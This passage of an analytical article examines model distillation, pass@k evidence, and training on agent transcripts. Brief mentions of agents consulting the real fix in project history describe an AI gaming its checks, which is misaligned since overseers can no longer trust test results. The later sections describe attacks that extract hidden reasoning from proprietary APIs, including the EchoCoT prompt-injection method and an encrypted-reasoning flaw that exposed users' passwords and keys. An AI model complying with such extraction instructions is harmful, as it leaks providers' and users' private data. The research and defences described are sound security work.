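| Reasoning steps in random order | 56.1 |
| Reasoning steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5 |

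The student model's performance held up when the traces contained many arithmetic errors, but fell when their steps were shuffled. The model had evidently learned arithmetic in earlier training and was learning from the traces how to organise a long attempt. Training on shuffled steps produced long answers full of phrases like "alternatively", often at the very beginning, before any other approach had been tried. The wrong-answer result should be interpreted cautiously, because a trace can contain mostly sound reasoning and still reach a wrong answer. Those problems were probably harder too, which may have offset some of the effect of the errors. Still, Guha and colleagues also gained nothing by filtering out wrong answers, and nearly half of Muennighoff and colleagues' 1,000 traces were incorrect.

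Li and colleagues also tested more directly whether training had drawn out abilities the models already had. They gave the original models several attempts at olympiad problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With 2 to 16 attempts, the original models did about as well as the trained ones with a single attempt. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts, and it gained little from training on the traces. The students seem to have learned to do reliably what they could already do occasionally. This reliability is still valuable because a user with a new problem usually has no answer key to identify a correct attempt.

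Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, carried the same idea much further. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) to 50%, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises only from 92% to nearly 100%, because the model could already solve the problem. If the model could never solve the problem before training, both figures rise from zero.

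Yue and colleagues found the first pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems and usually found at least one valid solution, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

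DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of a stronger model, by contrast, performed far better than its original model at every number of attempts the researchers tried. They concluded that distillation can give the student new reasoning patterns, whereas current reinforcement learning only makes existing ones more frequent.

That conclusion rests on one distilled model. The comparison also gives each model the same number of attempts rather than the same amount of text, and models distilled from reasoning models write far longer attempts. Their claim about reinforcement learning is also disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a well-ordered sequence of problems can take a model beyond its original abilities.

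Li and colleagues' evidence for elicitation and Yue and colleagues' evidence for teaching conflict less than they seem to, because the first comes mainly from a 32-billion-parameter student and 17,000 traces, and the second from a 7-billion-parameter student and 800,000 samples. The effect of the same data can depend heavily on the student. The 17,000 R1 traces that raised Li and colleagues' student from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME had no such effect on a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 14.3% in tests by Guha and colleagues. Their later models of that size reached 29.3% with 114,000 examples, 60.7% with a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million.

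The small student shouldn't have needed so many traces if they only brought out a skill it already had. Guha and colleagues also changed the questions and the teacher, so the number of traces isn't the whole explanation. But the most likely reading is that a strong student needs a few thousand traces to bring out skills it already has, while a weak one needs hundreds of thousands and learns something new from them. A modest leak of traces would therefore help a close competitor far more than a distant one.

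The Qwen2.5 models may already have been trained on other models' reasoning traces, so some of the ability that 1,000 examples brought out could have come from earlier distillation. That makes it harder to call any of this elicitation. DeepSeek was concerned enough about such exposure to repeat its reinforcement-learning experiment on a model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model.

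### Letting the teacher mark the student's work

All the student models described so far were trained on a teacher's work. In use, though, a model continues from its own text, including mistakes the teacher would never have made. A student trained only on the teacher's attempts gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Alternatively, the student can write the attempts and the teacher can judge them.

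In one version, known as on-policy distillation, the teacher's probabilities supply a judgement on every token. For each token y that the student wrote, training uses the difference

log p(y) − log q(y)

where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the difference is −1.39, and training makes the student less likely to choose it again. If the student gave it 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the difference is +1.10, and the token becomes more likely.

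This requires the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, and APIs that return probabilities only for tokens the teacher itself generated don't provide them. The calculation is straightforward with an open-weight teacher. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to keep turning to open-weight teachers, partly because the best ones are now strong and partly because they may be easier to distil from.

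In the other version, the teacher reads a whole attempt and returns a grade, which serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. This works with any API that returns text. Gudibande and colleagues mentioned the method in 2023 as something they hadn't tried, and Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek of using Claude this way. A grade carries much less information than a trace of several thousand tokens. A copier hardly needs the teacher's grades in mathematics and programming, because software can check the answers. They are more useful for work such as writing or research, where only a capable reader can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

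Either way, the student has to generate large numbers of its own attempts, which a copier can't buy through another company's API. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Nathan Lambert, points out that generating these attempts takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

### Distilling without logits

In 2026 the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo and the AI researcher Stanislav Fort objected that distilling a model through an API, without its logits, is impossible or very inefficient. The objection has some merit, since distillation originally meant matching the teacher's full probability distribution.

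Lambert acknowledges in Interconnects that distillation in this original sense is not possible through an API. He describes what people now call distillation as training on synthetic data, which he considers arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day.

The experiments show that he is right that it works, and that "impossible" is plainly wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues had only text from Gemini, and their student model closed 70% of the gap on AIME. DeepSeek owned R1 and could have used its logits, but it fine-tuned its students on ordinary samples and still got within about seven points of R1 on the same test.

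"Very inefficient" is harder to judge, because none of these teams trained the same student both with and without logits. The absolute cost is modest. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a dataset as large as OpenThoughts3 would cost about $100,000 to collect through an API, and one as large as Alpaca's about $100. The 2026 essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that the effect of distillation on Chinese laboratories is overstated, but it still describes frontier outputs as a relatively sample-efficient way to get a model started on reasoning.

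The missing logits may also matter less than the objection implies, because at many points in a derivation or a program, one continuation is nearly certain. If the teacher assigns a token a probability of 0.99, the student learns almost as much from that token as it would from the full distribution. Logits help most where several continuations are plausible, and there a copier can partly make up for the missing logits by collecting several answers to the same question, as Guha and colleagues did.

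Training on a teacher's text sometimes goes wrong, for reasons that have little to do with logits. Lambert notes that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem. In work by Gudibande and colleagues, student models lost factual accuracy after being trained on general conversations. QwQ was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 is the stronger model.

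On hard reasoning problems, withholding the teacher's reasoning trace hurts a student model far more than withholding its logits. Li and colleagues' student improved by almost ten points when trained on QwQ's complete traces, but lost seven when trained on only the final solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues could run their experiment because Gemini's API returned the model's reasoning. Google soon began to hide it, and Lambert thinks the company probably feared distillation.

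## Training on reasoning the provider hides

On hard reasoning problems, a student model learns far more from a teacher's reasoning trace than from its finished answer, so withholding the trace should protect a good deal of the teacher's ability. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its first reasoning model, o1, gave three reasons for hiding the trace: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring what the model thinks. OpenAI wanted to be able to check traces for signs of, say, a model manipulating its user. That meant not training the model to keep its reasoning presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show users the unpolished result. To partly make up for hiding the trace, it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer and showed users a summary, though both also give a copier more to train on.

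In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on the reasoning. He was unhappy with OpenAI's decision to hide it because developers lost a way to see how the model reached its answers.

Anthropic began hiding reasoning later. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but customers who wanted full reasoning from Claude 4 models had to ask their account team. Anthropic now says summaries prevent misuse, and several of its newest models may refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which each reasoning step is returned encrypted, with an optional summary.

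### Writing the missing reasoning

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write a plausible substitute for the missing trace, a method they call trace inversion. It requires a helper, which can be any reasoning model whose traces the copier can read.

The researchers first collected the helper's traces and answers for 10,000 public questions. A second model summarised each trace in the style of the target's summaries. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter inversion model to reconstruct the trace from the question, answer and summary, using the same cross-entropy loss as in ordinary distillation.

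Next, they sent 10,000 different questions to the target and collected its answers and summaries. The inversion model wrote a trace for each question, and the researchers fine-tuned a student on these invented traces followed by the target's real answers. The traces only have to give the student a sensible route from the question to the answer. They don't have to match the target's reasoning, which the inversion model never receives.

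The researchers tested how close the invented traces came to real ones by using DeepSeek-R1 as the target, since its reasoning is visible. The helper was the smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters. The invented traces averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 6,100 for R1's own, and scored 53 out of 100 for shared words. Asking an untrained model to fill in the reasoning produced traces of about 1,000 tokens that scored 35. Two independent solutions to the same problem would also share many words, so the overlap is weak evidence that the reasoning was the same.

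### The results against GPT-5.4 mini

The private target was GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Its answers to the 10,000 questions cost $173.28, or less than two cents each, including the hidden reasoning that OpenAI bills for. That figure excludes the computing power for the inversion model and the student.

The main student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tests were MATH-500, JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from India's engineering entrance exam) and LiveCodeBench.

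| Student's training material | MATH-500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Weak helper's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
| Inverted traces, weak helper | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| Inverted traces, R1 as helper | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
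| *GPT-5.4 mini itself* | 91.4% | 85.1% | 66.9% |

Training on inverted traces raised the student's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 43.7%, while training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone left it roughly unchanged at 27.6%. This is some evidence that hiding the reasoning failed to protect it, but the inverted traces closed only about 27% of the gap between the student's original score and GPT-5.4 mini's.

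In other cases, training on answers and summaries made the student much worse, so any method that avoids this harm looks impressive by comparison. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 42.1% on MATH-500 before training, 52.4% after training on inverted traces, and 16.4% after training on answers and summaries. The drop probably has more to do with format than with lost knowledge. The Qwen student scored 24.0% on JEEBench after training on R1's answers and summaries, compared with 1.6% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's.

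### How much came from the target

Training on R1's own traces also brought the Qwen student to 43.7% on JEEBench. The questions came from OpenThoughts-114k, a public dataset that already includes an R1 trace for each one, so a copier could have reached that score without querying GPT-5.4 mini or paying for R1's reasoning. On this test, GPT-5.4 mini's outputs added nothing measurable to what was freely available.

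Inversion does slightly better on MATH-500. The Qwen student scored 3.8 points higher with inverted traces than with R1's own, but the Llama student scored 7.2 points lower. The paper reports both 76.0% and 77.6% for what appears to be the same Qwen experiment, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

The weak helper shows more clearly what the target contributed. Training on the helper's own traces lowered the Qwen student's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 19.7%, while inversion with the same helper raised it to 31.6%. The helper's reasoning alone can't explain that 12-point difference, so GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries must have added something useful. But the student gained just 3.3 points over its original score, or about 6% of the gap to GPT-5.4 mini. The helper, a free model about a fifth of the student's size, scored 32.6%, so the copier would spend $173 and use a good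 deal of computing to get a model that does slightly worse on this test than the helper.

The experiments with R1 as the target allow a comparison of invented traces with real ones. Training on R1's real traces raised the Qwen student's JEEBench score by 15.4 points over no training, while training on traces inverted with the weak helper raised it by 8.0. When the inversion model had R1's answers but not its summaries, the gain fell to 1.4 points. Summaries therefore seem to help a copier a lot when its helper model is weak. Anthropic's newest models omit summaries by default, but this offers little protection when customers can turn them back on.

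Removing the summaries mattered much less with R1 as the helper and GPT-5.4 mini as the target, lowering the student's score only from 43.7% to 41.6%. This fits the idea that R1 supplied most of what the student learned. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that a student depends heavily on the order and organisation of a trace and much less on whether its final answer is right. In trace inversion, the helper supplies the organisation, while the target supplies the answer and some hints about the method.

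Zhang and colleagues point out that R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so inversion had little to add. They expect inversion to help most when the target is much stronger than any helper the copier has. That is plausible, and the weak-helper results support it. But a copier can use a much stronger helper than one with 1.5 billion parameters, since the best open-weight models are about three months behind the private ones. A convincing test would use one of those models as the helper and a frontier model as the target, then compare the result with training on the helper's own traces.

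The Qwen student improved with more queries, reaching 80.8% on MATH-500 and 44.5% on JEEBench with 15,000 questions. The researchers didn't report results for a student trained on 15,000 of R1's own traces, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.4 mini and how much from the larger training set.

The programming results were weak. With GPT-5.4 mini as the target, inverted traces did not improve the Qwen student's LiveCodeBench score and lowered the Llama student's from 13.1% to about 10%. With R1 as the target and its summaries available, the Qwen student's score rose from 28.9% to 30.9% with the weak helper and 32.2% with R1 as its own helper, but the Llama student's score fell again. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the invented traces read too much like mathematics and that their format doesn't suit the test. R1's real traces also hurt the Llama student, so inversion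 is not the only problem. Leaving the reasoning out of the coding examples raised that student's score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, from 20.7% to 51.2%, but lowered its LiveCodeBench score further.

### Recovering the hidden text itself

A copier who could obtain the target's real reasoning would not need an inversion model, and in 2026 several teams reported recovering such text. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled encrypted reasoning, which exposed the text. They estimated that decoding 10,000 long traces would have cost about $720. The attack stopped working after they reported the flaw.

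The researchers also decoded 315,320 pieces of reasoning from 6,708 transcripts that people had posted online, and found passwords and API keys in the reasoning. Some of this private information appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Anthropic now checks that encrypted reasoning sent back to its newest models comes from the same conversation.

In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead attacked models while they waited for a tool to return a result. A model has to keep its reasoning available during that wait, and the attack makes it copy the reasoning into visible output. They first tested this on three models whose reasoning traces they could see. They counted a recovery as near-verbatim if its length was within 10% of the original's and at least 90% of the original tokens matched.

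| Model | Near-verbatim | Within 1% on length and 99% of tokens matching |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 46.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30.8% | 22.8% |

For one physics question, DeepSeek's original trace had 21,106 tokens and the recovered copy had 21,109. Only three of the 1,132 lines differed, and only in notation. Traces this long were harder to recover than short ones. The attack also adds an instruction to the question, so the trace it recovers may differ from the one the model would normally write. The final answers matched the model's answers without the added instruction in 84% to 93% of cases, which suggests that the main line of reasoning usually stayed the same.

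Trace inversion, which reconstructs the trace from the answer and summary, never produced a near-verbatim copy on these models. Its output may still work as training data, since a trace can be useful without being authentic. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning extracted by prompting helped to train student models, although Qu and colleagues found that this approach gave near-verbatim copies for fewer than 2% of questions.

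The evidence on private models is much weaker. Qu and colleagues tested three Gemini and two Claude models but had no original traces for comparison, so they checked the recovered traces' length against the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported, and their content against the summary. Depending on the model, between 30% and 83% of the recovered traces came within 30% of the reported length. Among those that also had a summary, the recovered text supported an average of 85% to 99% of the summary's claims.

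Neither check is very demanding. The attack produces several versions and keeps the one closest to the reported length, so a good match is partly a result of that selection. Reasoning from a model that solved the same problem from scratch would probably also support most of the summary. The summaries are also not always accurate. Panfilov and colleagues describe a competition problem for which Claude Opus 4.8's summary described careful geometry, while the recovered reasoning began with the answer and a remark that the problem was a known one.

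Still, some of the recovered text would be odd in a new explanation written for a user. Text from a Gemini model included a made-up Google search, then switched to Chinese during an attempt to recall a textbook. At least part of the recovered text is probably genuine hidden reasoning, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

Qu and colleagues also tested defences on the three models with visible reasoning. Deleting the reasoning after each tool call stopped the attack, but models need that reasoning to continue their work. A standing instruction not to reveal their reasoning reduced the average near-verbatim rate from 46% to about 10%, even when the attacker adapted. Withholding all information about length left the rate at 12% to 15%.

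### Reasoning in the open

Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, used an ordinary API feature to get models to do their reasoning in a part of the response that customers can read. For most models they switched off the hidden reasoning first, so the text was new work and not a copy of an existing trace. They judged it by whether it did the same job. These are the results on 80 competition mathematics problems:

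| Model | No reasoning | Hidden or native reasoning | Readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.5% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 89.9% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not available | 97.5% | 93.8% |

The first two models normally show their reasoning, so the researchers could compare the texts directly. The readable reasoning shared nearly as many words with a native trace as two native traces on the same question shared with each other. For the private models, the researchers had only accuracy scores as evidence. In mathematics, scores fell sharply without the readable text, which is good evidence that the models relied mainly on it. The evidence is weaker on Humanity's Last Exam, where Opus 4.8 gained nine points from hidden reasoning but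 only three from readable reasoning.

The results for GPT-6 Astra call for more caution because its hidden reasoning can't be turned off. The researchers set it as low as possible, but the model may still have done some of the work there. They reported their observations to OpenAI and Anthropic, and several of Anthropic's newest models now reject an API setting that the method needs.

A copier wants text that leads to correct answers, and cares much less than someone studying the model's reasoning whether that text matches what the model would have thought in private. The more important unknown is how much training on such text would improve a student model. Panfilov, Qu, Luo and their colleagues did not train students on the reasoning they obtained, so nobody has shown how much it would add beyond traces from the best open-weight models. They did find that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were unusually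 good at predicting recovered Claude and GPT reasoning, but they stress that this can't establish that anyone trained those models on it.

Luo and colleagues came closest to testing usefulness by putting one model's readable reasoning, with the final answer removed, in another model's prompt. Traces from GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 worked well with every recipient, while Astra's worked well only with strong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano did much better with Astra's traces than without help, but fell well short of Astra's accuracy. Sometimes the weaker model answered incorrectly even though the trace already contained the correct answer.

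Astra's traces are short and dense. The researchers counted a median of 27 steps in its traces on the mathematics problems, compared with 60 for Sol, 96 for Opus 4.8 and 136 for Sonnet 5. Astra explored fewer side paths and left out routine algebra and familiar facts, which a strong model reading the trace can fill in but a weak one may not be able to. The traces also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that brevity was the cause.

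If the same pattern holds in training, a terse frontier model's traces would be good training data for models close to it in capability but poor data for much weaker ones. Luo and colleagues predict that writing out the missing steps would restore most of a trace's value to weaker models. A copier could presumably use a capable open-weight model to fill in those steps.

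## Training agents on transcripts of a stronger model's work

A provider can hide a model's reasoning but not the commands that run on the customer's computer, so a transcript of an agent's work still reveals much of the model's method. Since late 2024, researchers have trained smaller models on such transcripts, mostly in software repair, where automatic tests can check the result.

### What a transcript holds

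A transcript pairs each of the agent's actions with what the environment returned, as *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes. In this shortened, invented example, a user has complained that a calendar program leaves out the last day of the month when exporting events.

| Step | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code for the export function | Two files mention it |
| 2 | Open the first file | The function stops just before the end date |
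| 3 | Write a test with an event on January 31 | The test fails, which reproduces the bug |
| 4 | Change the function to include the end date | The edit goes through |
| 5 | Run all visible tests | The new test passes, but an older one fails because events on February 1 now appear twice |
| 6 | Open the second file | It adds an extra day to make up for the original bug |
| 7 | Remove the extra day | The edit goes through |
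| 8 | Run all visible tests again | All pass |
| Afterwards | None | The task's hidden tests pass |

The finished answer would be two small edits. The transcript also shows that the agent reproduced the bug before changing anything, and how it recovered when its first repair broke something else.

Training works as in ordinary distillation, except that the loss usually covers only the tokens the agent wrote:

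L(transcript) = −(1/M) Σₜ mₜ log q(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 1 for a token the agent wrote and 0 for a token from the task description or a tool, and M is the number of tokens the agent wrote. The student still reads the tool results, so it can learn what to do after a given error message, but it doesn't have to learn to predict the message. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) found in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that training on tool results as well made the final model worse.

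### Discarding failed runs

Each task comes with hidden tests, so researchers can keep only the transcripts of attempts that pass. For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) collected 17,906 attempts at 8,686 software tasks, and 6,457 of those attempts (36%) succeeded. Training on many of the teacher's solutions to the same task made the student worse, so they kept at most three transcripts per task, which left 5,016.

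The tests can reject correct fixes and accept wrong ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym, a widely used collection, and found that 55% had a test that could reject a correct fix. Some tests, for instance, relied on a function name that the task never mentioned. A 9-billion-parameter model also wrote fixes for a cleaned set of these tasks, and at least 26% of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong.

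Keeping only successful transcripts also removes the hardest tasks, which may be the most instructive. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports a gain of 8 points from adding transcripts for tasks on which an ordinary teacher run would have failed. Using the same compute for four times as many ordinary runs did not match that gain.

Even a successful run can include repeated commands, failed tool calls or a look at the real fix in the project's later history. *SWE-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) scored 32,161 successful transcripts for such flaws and kept the best 10%, spread across different kinds of issue. It also excluded the least useful parts of each transcript from the training loss. The scores below are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems from real Python projects.

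| Student | Before training | All 32,161 transcripts | Random 10% | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2% | 36.8% | 26.6% | 39.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.4% | 41.4% | 39.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.8% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 53.2% |

Training on about 3,200 random transcripts barely helped these student models or made them worse, so someone who obtained a modest, unsorted batch might gain little. The small selected set came from a much larger one, as did Muennighoff and colleagues' 1,000 reasoning traces. The selection also used the known correct fixes, which a stolen customer log wouldn't include.

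### The open experiments

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 491 successful transcripts from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The transcripts averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. Qwen's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

Much of that gain was probably elicitation. The untrained model repeated the same action three times in a row in 29% of its runs in OpenHands, a scaffold that leaves the planning to the model. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier problems, it solved 3.0% in OpenHands but 19.0% in MoatlessTools, which takes the model through fixed stages. Training on 491 transcripts from stronger models raised the OpenHands score to 15.3%, a smaller improvement than the untrained model got from switching scaffolds.

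Yang, Lieret and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. They fine-tuned the same base model on their 5,016 transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it reached 30.7% on SWE-bench Lite. On SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 6.8% to 40.2%, closing 65% of the gap with Claude, which scored 58.2% in the same scaffold. Each attempt had a spending limit of $2, so all 17,906 attempts would have cost at most about $36,000. Creating the tasks cost another $1,360 and took about 20 hours of human work.

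The student often failed by getting stuck. More than a quarter of its runs contained ten or more similar actions in a row, compared with fewer than 4% of Claude's. When it finished without hitting a limit, its fixes were right 60% of the time, nearly as often as Claude's (63%). Getting stuck is the usual weakness of models trained only on a teacher's attempts, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) also describes it in agents.

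By 2026, many of the largest open projects used open-weight teachers. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) trained on 313,000 transcripts from Qwen3-Coder-480B, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used 100,000 from GLM-4.7. But *SWE-MeM* (2026) still used a private teacher, GPT-5.1, to produce training transcripts.

| Study | Student | Transcripts | Teacher | Before | After |
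|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 491 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Yang, Lieret and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5,016 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Ludwig and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 313,000 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Not given | 62.2% |
| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 | GLM-4.7 | 29.1% | 54.0% |

If Ludwig and colleagues' student model started at the 7.0% that Pan and colleagues measured, it closed about 88% of the gap to its teacher, which scored 69.6%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 22.0% to 64.0%.

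Larger student models score higher. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA reached 74.3% with a 120-billion-parameter model in October 2026, but the same model scored only 15.7% on a harder test of long software tasks.

### More transcripts, new tasks and other scaffolds

Scores keep rising with more transcripts, but slowly. When Ludwig and colleagues increased a 14-billion-parameter student's training set from 4,000 to 150,000 examples, its score rose from 42.1% to 49.1%, an average of about 1.3 points per doubling. The gains were largest in the first few doublings. *SWE-Dev* (2025) found that larger students benefited more from extra data.

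The variety of transcripts matters as well as their number. When Raoof and colleagues enlarged their dataset by having the teacher attempt the same tasks again, scores levelled off between 31,600 and 100,000 transcripts. Scores kept rising when they also rewrote one group of 997 tasks into more than 21,000 versions. Yang, Lieret and colleagues kept the number of transcripts at 700 and found that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of software projects covered.

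What students learn partly carries over to new tasks. Ludwig and colleagues trained their student only on Python, but it solved 44.1% of problems in other programming languages, compared with 54.7% for the teacher. Raoof and colleagues set aside five tests while they developed their dataset. Their student's score rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on a medical records test and from 9.3% to 44.0% on a finance test, but only from 28.9% to 32.4% on a programming test in several languages. A model trained without medical transcripts probably didn't learn much medicine, so the largest gains more likely came from learning to use tools and finish a task.

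Moving to another scaffold is harder, since each has its own tools and command formats. Singhal and colleagues report that transcripts from a single scaffold transfer poorly to others, so they collected over a million transcripts from more than ten scaffolds. In an early version of the experiment, their larger model improved in every scaffold they tested, by an average of 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, although only a tenth of the added training data were transcripts.

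They also directly tested what the transcripts added. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of software data, once with transcripts and once without, then gave both versions the same further training. The version with transcripts scored 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified, and the version without scored 60.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, the scores were 25.1% and 18.5%. The further training was designed for agents, so these differences show what extra transcripts add for a student model that already gets plenty of agent training.

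### Strong models can be poor teachers

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared four teacher models on the same tasks, using 8,100 successful transcripts from each. All scores are for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns | 8-billion student | 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
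| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude did best on the tasks, but students trained on its transcripts scored lowest. The researchers attribute this to Claude skipping steps that a weaker model needs to see. DeepSeek more often inspected a file before acting on it. When the researchers left those inspections out of the loss, the larger student's score fell to 17.2%, compared with 19.1% when they left out the same number of random steps. The difference is less than two tasks, so it is weak evidence. Training on 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs brought the larger student to 16.1%, about the same as training on 8,100 successful Claude runs.

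Raoof and colleagues saw the same pattern with five teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest on their tests, but its student scored 21.7% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, while students of the four open-weight teachers scored 26.0% to 33.3%. Sometimes the cause is trivial. According to *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), transcripts from OpenAI's o3-mini made a student stop calling tools, because o3-mini often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns. Putting both in the same turn solved the problem.

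These results fit Luo and colleagues' finding that weaker models made poor use of GPT-6 Astra's terse reasoning. They don't show that frontier transcripts are worthless to a copier, because Yang, Tao and colleagues used only tasks that all four teachers had solved, which removes a frontier model's main advantage. Their students were also far weaker than today's best open-weight models. But for small students, free transcripts from an open-weight model are at least as good as a frontier model's.

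### What the tasks and tests contribute

A model can learn from a set of tasks with automatic tests through reinforcement learning, even without a teacher. The results of that training are the baseline for judging what leaked transcripts add.

Early attempts to train a student model on its own successful runs achieved little. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of these runs to the 491 from stronger models, the student's score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. In MoatlessTools, training on its own successes raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score only from 19.0% to 19.7%.

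Reinforcement learning on a larger scale did better. Raoof and colleagues' results include DeepSWE-Preview, which another team trained from the same Qwen3-32B without a teacher:

| Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on 4,500 tasks | 42.2% | 26.7% |
| 100,000 transcripts from GLM-4.7 | 54.0% | 44.8% |

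Reinforcement learning alone produced a little over half as much gain as training on transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, but less than a fifth as much on average. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different tasks and amounts of computing power.

Transcripts seem to matter most for getting a weak model started, because reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce if the model fails every attempt at a task. Raoof and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model solved 5.3% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified before training and 1.0% after reinforcement learning alone. Training it on transcripts instead raised its score to 23.7%, and reinforcement learning afterward raised it to 35.7%.

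A newer base model may not need to start from a stronger model's transcripts. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning without any transcripts to raise Qwen3.5-9B from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Stronger models still helped prepare the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, and GPT-5.6 Sol repaired many of them. The paper reports that tasks written by the student model also brought strong improvements.

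Transcripts can also provide most of the benefit without tests. For 300,000 of Ludwig and colleagues' transcripts, the teacher could read and edit files but couldn't run the project's code, and no tests checked its fixes. Training on these transcripts alone brought the 32-billion-parameter student to 57.5%, and adding 13,000 transcripts in which the teacher could run the code raised that to 62.2%. A copier with enough transcripts therefore doesn't need to rebuild the environments they came from.

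### Notes and skill files in the prompt

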